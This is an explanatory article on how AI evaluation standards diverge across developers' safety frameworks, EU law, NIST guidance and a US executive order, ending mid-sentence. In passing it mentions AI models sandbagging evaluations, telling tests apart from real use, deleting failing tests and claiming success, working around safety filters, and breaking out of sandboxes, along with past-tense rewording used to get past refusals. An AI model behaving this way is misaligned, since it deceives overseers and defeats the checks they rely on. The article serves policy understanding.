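# Fragmentation of AI evaluation standards across developers and regulators

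## What an AI evaluation standard is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies that train general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, need these tests because they cannot work out a model's abilities from its design. Training sets billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers whether it will help a stranger write malware. Companies and governments partly base their decisions about releasing models on evaluation results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts.

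An evaluation standard is a rule or agreed practice on what to test, how to run the test, what result counts, what to report, or who checks. Standards can be company policies, voluntary technical guidance, or law. No single body writes them. A developer (the company that trains a model) tests mainly against its own standard, and a government institute or outside nonprofit may then test the same model against a different one.

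*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji et al., 2025) traces how car safety moved from blaming drivers to measuring the "crashworthiness" of the car, with a 1966 American law and a public agency to enforce the standards. It is much harder to agree on what a test should measure for general-purpose AI models, because developers build them to be open-ended, while a car has one main job.

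The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study based partly on interviews with 16 experts, found no agreed terminology or set of methods for evaluating AI. Some people used "evaluation" only for tests of the model itself, while others included studies of its effects on users and society. "Benchmark" is easy to define as a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An evaluation may use one benchmark, several or none.

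### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures how well a model can perform a task. In one test, researchers place an AI agent in a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and record how far it gets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes this test as the best public proxy for the hacking ability that worries developers, but not as a direct estimate of success against real targets.

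A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has several options. An evaluator might give the model a hundred programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, then count how often it deletes the failing test and reports success.

Safeguard evaluations measure a model's protections, such as its training to refuse certain requests and the filters on its output. A "red team" plays the attacker and rewords forbidden requests until one gets through. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which just putting a harmful request into the past tense got past a model's safety training.

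Tests of the three can give different results for the same model. A model with a dangerous skill and good safeguards looks harmless if the evaluator leaves the safeguards on and alarming if they are off. Propensity can also distort a capability test. Researchers have seen models perform below their real ability under evaluation, which they call sandbagging, and models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. An evaluator who sees a low score therefore has to ask whether the model was unable to do the task or was holding back.

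### The five layers of a standard

A complete standard would specify five things: what to test, how to run the test, what result triggers action, what to report and who checks. To see why each one matters, suppose a developer has trained a new model and fears it could help someone without laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen.

**What to test.** That fear is too broad to score, so the developer tests something narrower, such as whether the model can explain why a routine laboratory experiment failed. Its staff write 200 questions of this kind. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public testing bodies, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance and to justify its link to the real world. Another developer with the same fear might reasonably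 choose an uplift study, in which some novices attempt a laboratory task with the model's help and others with only an internet search. Both developers could call their test a biology evaluation.

The developer now needs a protocol, which sets out the test's tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring. Part of the work is elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training to bring out the model's full ability. With a poor prompt, a model may fail questions it could otherwise have answered.

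During elicitation, an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts on the same questions ends up with prompts that suit only those questions. The network therefore advises splitting the questions into separate sets. Following its rule of thumb, the developer might use 4 questions to explore, 146 to tune the prompts and 50 for the final score. Scoring on only 50 questions makes the result less precise. If the model answers 15 of them correctly, its score is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

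The counting rule matters even more. Say the model has a 30% chance of answering any question correctly on any one attempt. If the evaluator averages over attempts, the expected score is 30%. If the evaluator allows five attempts and counts a question as solved when at least one succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. (This assumes independent attempts and equally hard questions. Uneven difficulty shrinks the gap, and closes it only if the model always or never solves each question.)

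**What result triggers action.** A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Suppose this developer sets its threshold at 50%. For the same model and questions, it would release the model as planned under the averaging rule but would have to add safeguards first under the five-attempt rule.

Real thresholds are often vaguer than a percentage. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a structure of nested "if-then" commitments, and the "if" may be that a model can "meaningfully assist" novices in making a weapon. Somebody must then judge whether a score of 30% on a set of laboratory questions amounts to meaningful assistance.

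**What to report.** Developers usually publish results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The card could give only a result, such as 30%, or also include the number of attempts, the prompts, the state of the safeguards and the margin of error. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim writes that the minimum to report is exactly what was done, by whom, how, and with what outputs. He complains that many AI firms release too little for outsiders to understand what they evaluated.

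Public testing bodies have partly agreed on how to report evaluations. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the network agree that a report should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation behind it. They have not agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be, or on how much evaluators should disclose when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Publishing the 200 questions in a biology test could create that risk. It would also let the questions leak into the training data of later models, which could then score well because they had seen the answers.

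**Who checks.** The result might be reviewed by the developer's own staff, a government institute, a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside both developer and government that tests models or checks a developer's claims), or nobody. Checking can mean running the 50 questions again, reading the model's answers, or confirming only that the company followed its own procedure. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether developers comply with their own safety policies. In November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that build the models.

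### Fragmentation

Standards are fragmented when they differ on any of these layers, or when some of them leave a layer out. Omissions are harder to spot than differences, such as one company allowing a single attempt and another allowing five, because a document can cover one layer thoroughly and skip the next. The network's guidance explains in detail how to run automated tests, but it excludes the interpretation of results, as well as propensity tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies. Company policies also have gaps. In 2025 the nonprofit evaluator METR compared twelve of them and found capability thresholds in nine, according to figures that Anterola and colleagues cite.

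Some differences are harmless, or even necessary. Identical prompts are useful for testing which model responds better to a given prompt, but they mislead when the aim is to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluations cannot be "one size fits all". Differences cause problems when people assume that two results measure the same thing and they don't.

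Fragmentation can have four effects, and the biology test can illustrate all of them.

- Repeated tests: the developer runs much the same test again for each institute or regulator that wants a different protocol. This costs money. Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of one academic test suite on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in access fees and 20,000 hours of processor time.
- Untested risks: several standards may call for a biology test while none calls for a test of some other danger. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers' policies give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and to sexual images made without consent.
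- Results that cannot be compared: one system card shows 30% and another 83%, and a reader cannot tell whether the models differ or only the counting rules.
- Claims that cannot be checked: the developer states that its model is below the threshold, but the questions and the protocol are private.

Anterola and colleagues think the last two contribute to a larger problem. If outsiders can neither compare nor audit thresholds, a company can adopt a weaker trigger and still claim to meet commitments like its rivals', which puts pressure on the rivals to match it. This argument from incentives is plausible, but it does not by itself show how often companies have weakened a threshold for that reason.

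### Who writes and applies the standards

Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on dangerous capabilities, thresholds, tests and safeguards. Several developers also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes shared guidance.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Both take part in the international network, which has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore.

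The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they meet the Act by following the voluntary EU Code of Practice. Harmonised standards, a kind of European technical standard, carry more legal weight, because anyone who follows them is legally presumed to meet the law's requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is also developing a standard for evaluating language models.

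Third-party evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes them as small groups, mostly nonprofits, that are still establishing themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the minimum conditions for such evaluators' work.

### From 2023 to December 2026

Developers published the first frontier safety frameworks in 2023, the same year Britain and the United States founded public institutes to test models. Eleven jurisdictions now have such a body, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI website. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks. The EU's AI Act entered into force that year, and the public institutes formed a network in November.

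In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks. The European Commission released the Code of Practice on 10 July, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. California passed SB 53, a law on the transparency of safety frameworks and incident reporting. Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

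Early in 2026, CAISI sought comments on draft guidance for benchmark tests and acknowledged in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". In June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for government testing of frontier models. The network issued its guidance in July. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the expert report of the same name, the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act were due to begin on 2 August.

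Attention then turned to who should evaluate AI models. During the year, AI agents being tested for hacking ability had attacked real business and government websites, and the heads of leading developers afterwards committed to outside evaluation. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Late that month, Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

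Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate audit. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. In Washington, the proposed Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law. Ted Lieu, co-chair of the House AI caucus, called in September for a committee vote on the bill.

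## How developers set their own standards

The company that trains a model usually writes the rules for deciding whether to release it. It publishes them in a frontier safety framework, which Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), the developer should choose a measure of danger and a measure of protection, then specify how much protection is required once the danger reaches a given threshold. In a hypothetical framework, if novices complete a dangerous laboratory task twice as often with the model's help as without it, the model's filters must stop 99% of attempts to get that help. If the filters stop only 90%, the developer pauses until they improve.

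Real frameworks are much vaguer. Anthropic's treatment of chemical and biological weapons is a good example of why, because the company published its judgements on several models in the second half of 2026.

### Choosing the danger and the threshold

A developer starts by deciding which dangers to track. Nine of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied track two to four, mostly from the same short list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI systems. OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for including a risk, which has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them too immature. Most companies don't explain their omissions.

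Next, the developer asks who might cause the harm and what currently stops them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons because Anthropic worries about two kinds of people.

A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use a known weapon. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background.

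CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic considers a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but lacks any of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for such a specialist. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with those of a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because if Anthropic compared each model with the previous month's, none might ever seem to add much.

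The two thresholds differ in kind, because a model could teach novices very well and still be useless to a world-class laboratory. A developer therefore can't use a single test for both and simply raise the pass mark for the second.

### Testing the model and judging the result

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists automated tests for CB-2, such as designing RNA sequences and predicting which variants of a virus's shell will package properly. High scores would show skill at parts of a specialist's job but not that the model could do the whole job, so Anthropic also gives experts a hard problem to work on with the model.

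*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Some participants worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others on a scenario involving rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a September model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2.

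That conclusion looks right on this evidence, since a model whose best plans score 3 out of 10 is not a substitute for a world-leading specialist. thezvi agrees with the conclusion but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed it. It is unclear, for example, whether a score of 5 out of 10 or a month of saved work would have been enough. Anthropic gives no number in its policy and writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

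Anthropic based its case for Opus 5.5 on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Comparison saves work when models come out every few weeks, but it also carries forward any mistake in the earlier judgement, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty".

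Anthropic had been even less sure about the earlier Mythos 5. It placed that model below CB-2 too, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, the group CB-2 is about. Both judgments can be right, because a model can help a weapons team a great deal without replacing the specialist the team lacks. But the classification then depends on where to draw the line between helping and replacing, which a test score alone probably can't settle.

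Under Anthropic's policy, its own experts draft a regular Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

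### Safeguards, release and the system card

Once a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic applies protections it calls ASL-3. Automated filters block dangerous requests, vetted users can get exemptions, outsiders earn bounties for finding ways past the filters, and security controls make the model harder to steal. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic commits to keeping at least these protections whatever its competitors do.

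Anthropic's commitment for CB-2 is weaker than its recommendation for the industry as a whole. It plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses of the model. For the industry, it recommends safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably, and security that roughly matches level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. The policy lists Anthropic's own plans and its industry recommendations in separate columns of a table, so readers have to check which column a safeguard appears in to know whether Anthropic has committed to it.

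The threshold a model reaches doesn't fully determine its safeguards. On its transparency hub, Anthropic (2026) classes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at CB-1 and below CB-2. Yet Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also limit dual-use biology research, while the two smaller models have the narrower set from an earlier release. This difference is sensible because Opus 5.5 is much better at such research, but it means readers can learn little from "CB-1" alone about what a model will refuse.

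Developers often decide who gets which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block exploit writing and most biology research tasks, and an older Claude model answers those requests instead. Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and maintains that the safeguards are just as robust.

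The system card then reports the tests. The one for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from biological weapons to the model's welfare. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and brought in external testers for some. In the Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, Anthropic argues that the benefits of its models justify their risks. It may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law, but it has to disclose that each redaction exists.

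### Cyber thresholds, and how other developers differ

The table of thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not include cyber. The company covers it in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with laws such as California's. The framework sorts models into tiers, and a model reaches Tier 2, as quoted by thezvi, if it can conduct cyber operations "completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence".

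Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Tier 2, a conclusion that could not be drawn from its benchmark scores alone. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, as Help Net Security reports, and scored near the maximum on ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's main hacking benchmarks. It also solved 341 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym, a harder set that includes some impossible tasks. These benchmarks measure finding weaknesses and building attacks on them, but Tier 2 also requires the model to run a whole operation alone and adapt when defenders respond.

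The word "novel" is also ambiguous here. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla, said in a statement quoted by Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic presumably means more by a novel offensive capability than an unknown browser bug, but the threshold's wording does not specify how much more.

Meta instead defines one cyber threshold by the target and the state of its defences. The 2025 version of its framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, sets this threshold at the "automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment". A model that broke into such a network by combining known techniques could cross Meta's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

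| Threshold | Who carries out the harm | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help them make and use a known weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded expert team | Replace a scarce specialist in developing a novel weapon |
| Anthropic, cyber Tier 2 | The model, acting alone | Run complete operations, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt |
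| Meta, cyber (2025) | The model, acting alone | Break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used different risk categories in the frameworks current in 2025. Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four dangers Stelling and colleagues looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and automated AI research. OpenAI went into more detail on autonomy, separately tracking whether a model can act alone over long periods, deliberately underperform on tests, copy itself or undermine its safeguards.

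A developer's standards can cover a risk without committing the company to act on it. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which leave the company free to do nothing.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the group SaferAI, assessed what companies had committed themselves to by scoring the frameworks of twelve developers that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. (Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral AI, had not published one.) They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A criterion might be whether the company defines the greatest risk it is willing to accept, or whether it names an executive responsible for risk. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for meeting the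 highest standard.

The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

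The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring company on each criterion. That score is three times the median, so most developers could improve a lot by borrowing text that a competitor already considers workable. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can also borrow from other industries. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

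Companies would gain less by borrowing from one another on risk analysis, where even the combined score is 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" that no company had tied to a measurement. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of danger not already on its list.

The percentages need careful reading. The scale describes an ideal that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, so 34% is not a failing grade. They scored only what the frameworks contain, so a company with good practices but a thin document scores badly, while one that sets a clear threshold far too high scores well. The scoring also involved judgement, though the team published its reasons for all 780 scores. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati developer, write its framework, which came third. The study scored version 2.2 of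 Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Other raters disagree about the order, and there is no common standard for grading company standards. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, because it counts safety research and other evidence besides the framework.

### What the Frontier Model Forum leaves to its members

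The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, has only partly narrowed these differences. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) records that every member has published a framework and that every framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks also share a basic design, in which each specifies the point where a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

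Each firm still decides for itself where that point lies, whether the evidence shows that a model has reached it, and which safeguards are enough. The agreement therefore covers what to test far better than which result should trigger action. Two members could look at the same 341 solved tasks on ExploitGym, reach opposite decisions about safeguards, and both be following the Forum's common approach.

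Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, count the Forum's technical guidance among several parallel efforts, including those of the UK AISI, the European Commission, NIST and Chinese institutions. They see an advantage in guidance that is easy to update, but they worry that without work to identify shared problems, these efforts will duplicate one another and leave people confused about which guidance applies where.

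### The case for self-written standards, and the conflict of interest

A serious argument for developers writing their own standards is that they know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer has every snapshot of a model from training, a version without safeguards, and records of how its own staff use the model. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored exchanges. An outsider with a few weeks of ordinary access would probably have missed these cases.

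Another advantage is that developers can revise their own standards quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Formal standards bodies rarely move that fast, and Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose models. With so little scientific consensus, a detailed rule written today could soon require the wrong test. Keeping weapons evaluations inside the company also lowers the risk that dangerous details leak.

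All this more strongly supports letting developers design and run tests than letting them make the final judgment on the results. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

A company loses money when it finds its own model too dangerous to sell, which can bias its judgment even if it is honest. Thresholds are vague and the evidence is mixed, so there is nearly always a respectable reason to go ahead. When Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with safety training removed could run a simulated influence campaign, the score fell within the range associated with Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, arguing that the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both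 points are fair, but a developer has less reason to look for flaws in a test when its model scores safely below the threshold.

Even with a numeric threshold, it can be unclear whether a developer has met its own standard. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the work. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model was not doubling the speed of the company's research. thezvi objected that the point estimate was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so nobody could rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic updated the filing for its stock-market listing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns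 the current model and the second its successors, but someone who read only the system card would have had the wrong idea about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

Companies can also change their own standards. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, according to a scorecard that Stelling and colleagues cite. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove why xAI removed them.

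Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping risk from its models acceptably low regardless of what rivals did. In February 2026 it retreated from that commitment and moved the more ambitious measures into its recommendations for the whole industry. It has argued openly that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could fall across the industry as a result.

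Developers sometimes set strict standards despite commercial pressure. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which must have lost it customers among biologists. It also gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than other models at the same threshold. Outside bodies, including METR and the UK AISI, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release.

Outside review of Anthropic's reasoning is less developed than outside review of its model. Anthropic wants reviewers who have no financial stake in the company and do not depend entirely on AI developers for their income. It requires a full review when a Risk Report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for the public to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also call for an outside review of any Risk Report, though the company may keep that review private.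 Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations do this work yet.

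## How public bodies set standards for testing

Public bodies have written much more about how to run a careful test than about which results should stop a release. EU law binds the developers of the most capable models, while American, British and international guidance on testing is voluntary.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is law; the code is a voluntary way to comply | Which risks to test, how good the tests must be, what to report to the regulator, when to bring in outsiders | The exact protocol; the result that triggers action |
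| NIST AI 800-2 (US, draft) | Voluntary | How to run and report benchmark tests | Which dangers to test; thresholds; who checks |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Binds federal agencies; developers may opt in | A secret cyber test, a threshold and an agency to judge | Every other danger; public reporting |
| UK AISI's testing | No regulatory powers | The institute's own tests and methods | Thresholds; any duty to act on a result |
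| International network's guidance | Voluntary | How to run automated tests | Thresholds; who checks; tests of agents and safeguards |
| China's basic security requirements (2024) | Part of the registration process for public chatbots | Content risks, number of questions, pass marks | The questions themselves; most dangerous capabilities |

### The EU's law and its code

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing.

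Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. These two requirements are in tension, because a protocol becomes standard when many people agree on it and stop changing it, which usually takes years, while the state of the art can change between one model release and the next. The harmonised standards that might resolve this are late, so for now companies mainly rely on the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply. A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet Article 55 and has to convince the European Commission in some other way.

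The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess all four of these risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Most company frameworks draw on the same short list. The code accepts many kinds of test, including question sets, red-teaming, simulations and uplift studies.

Appendix 3 then requires the tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. The earlier hypothetical biology test, with its 200 laboratory questions, can illustrate each term.

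Internal validity means that the score reflects how the model did on the test and not a fault in the method. A high score would not be internally valid if the questions had leaked into the model's training data. External validity means that the score is a fair guide to what happens outside the test. A model might answer every question correctly and still be little use to a novice working in a lab. Reproducibility means that another team with the same questions, code and settings would get about the same result. A test can easily meet one condition and fail another. For example, leaked questions would give a very reproducible score that lacked internal validity.

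All three conditions apply to each test separately. One developer could satisfy the appendix with a question set and another with an uplift study, and nobody could compare their results. So the code improves individual tests without giving developers the standardised protocols that Article 55 mentions.

The code also requires elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could manage, and evaluation teams to be qualified and have enough time and access. Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe for that risk, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Because there are so few established evaluators, the second exception could matter a lot.

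The code mostly lets developers decide which test results should trigger action. Each signatory defines its own measurable risk tiers and explains why it considers a given level of risk acceptable. One company could set its biology threshold at 30% and another at 50%, and both could comply if they justified their numbers. Signatories report their results to the Commission's AI Office before release, but the public may get only a summary.

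The AI Office has much stronger powers than the other testing bodies in Europe and America. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can demand documents. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access. It can also require developers to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

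The office could eventually use these powers to fill some of the gaps in the code. To find a company's biology test inadequate, it would need its own view of what counts as adequate, and other developers would presumably take note. Until it makes such decisions, developers have to guess how much testing "state of the art" requires.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

In the United States, published guidance on testing comes mainly from NIST and CAISI, an office within NIST. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The next month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, complained that the Biden administration had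 "hijacked" NIST and turned it into a safety-testing agency. He wanted NIST to define what makes a good evaluation and let industry do the evaluating, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*.

The main document from this work is NIST AI 800-2, the draft on benchmark tests that CAISI released in January 2026. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it for technical staff at developers, third-party evaluators and organisations that use AI models. NIST asked commenters which practices were already best practice and which were still emerging, so it wasn't sure how much of the draft described a consensus. The international network's guidance still cited the draft version in July.

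AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks, and CAISI promised guidelines on other kinds of test. In November it followed up by seeking comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives its user, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration now requires federal agencies to use for AI.

NIST has also issued two other drafts and started a testing programme, and they take rather different approaches to standardisation:

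- In July it published draft templates for documenting AI models and data. They contain the word "shall", but NIST explains that this binds only people who choose to claim conformity.
- The same month it launched a programme that tests models on hidden datasets with common scoring, so that developers can't train on the questions. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety.
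- In August it proposed a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with relying on "one-size-fits-all tests".

Common tests and tailored tests are both useful. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how it handles that hospital's records, while a government comparing twenty models needs to ask them all the same questions. But a developer could follow NIST's advice faithfully and still produce results that can't be compared with other developers' results.

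CAISI has come closer to a shared test for chemistry. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions built in partnership with CAISI. The questions cover chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, and Scale keeps them private. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, about 30 frontier models averaged around 50% accuracy, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

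Testing 30 models on the same questions makes their scores easier to compare, but the scores come without a threshold, so it is unclear whether 67% is cause for concern. Scale's research lead said the aim was to find out how much a novice could gain from a model, which a question set can measure only indirectly.

### The June 2026 order and its secret test

In June 2026, the US government set up a separate route for testing advanced hacking ability. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The order gives NIST only a consulting role in designing the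 system.

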